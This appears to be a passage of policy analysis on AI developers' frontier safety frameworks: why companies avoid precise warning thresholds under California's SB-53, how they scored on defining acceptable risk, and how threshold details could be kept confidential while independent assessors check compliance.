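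A developer might also avoid committing to precise warning levels. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a specific promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Warning levels worded this vaguely would not change how the decision is made now.

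Publishing precise threshold levels could create a security problem, because a list of bottlenecks and test results might show an attacker where a model is most useful. Developers could publish the rule and the response it triggers in general terms and keep the details confidential. The public would then have to rely on independent assessors with access to those details to confirm that a developer had followed its own rule.
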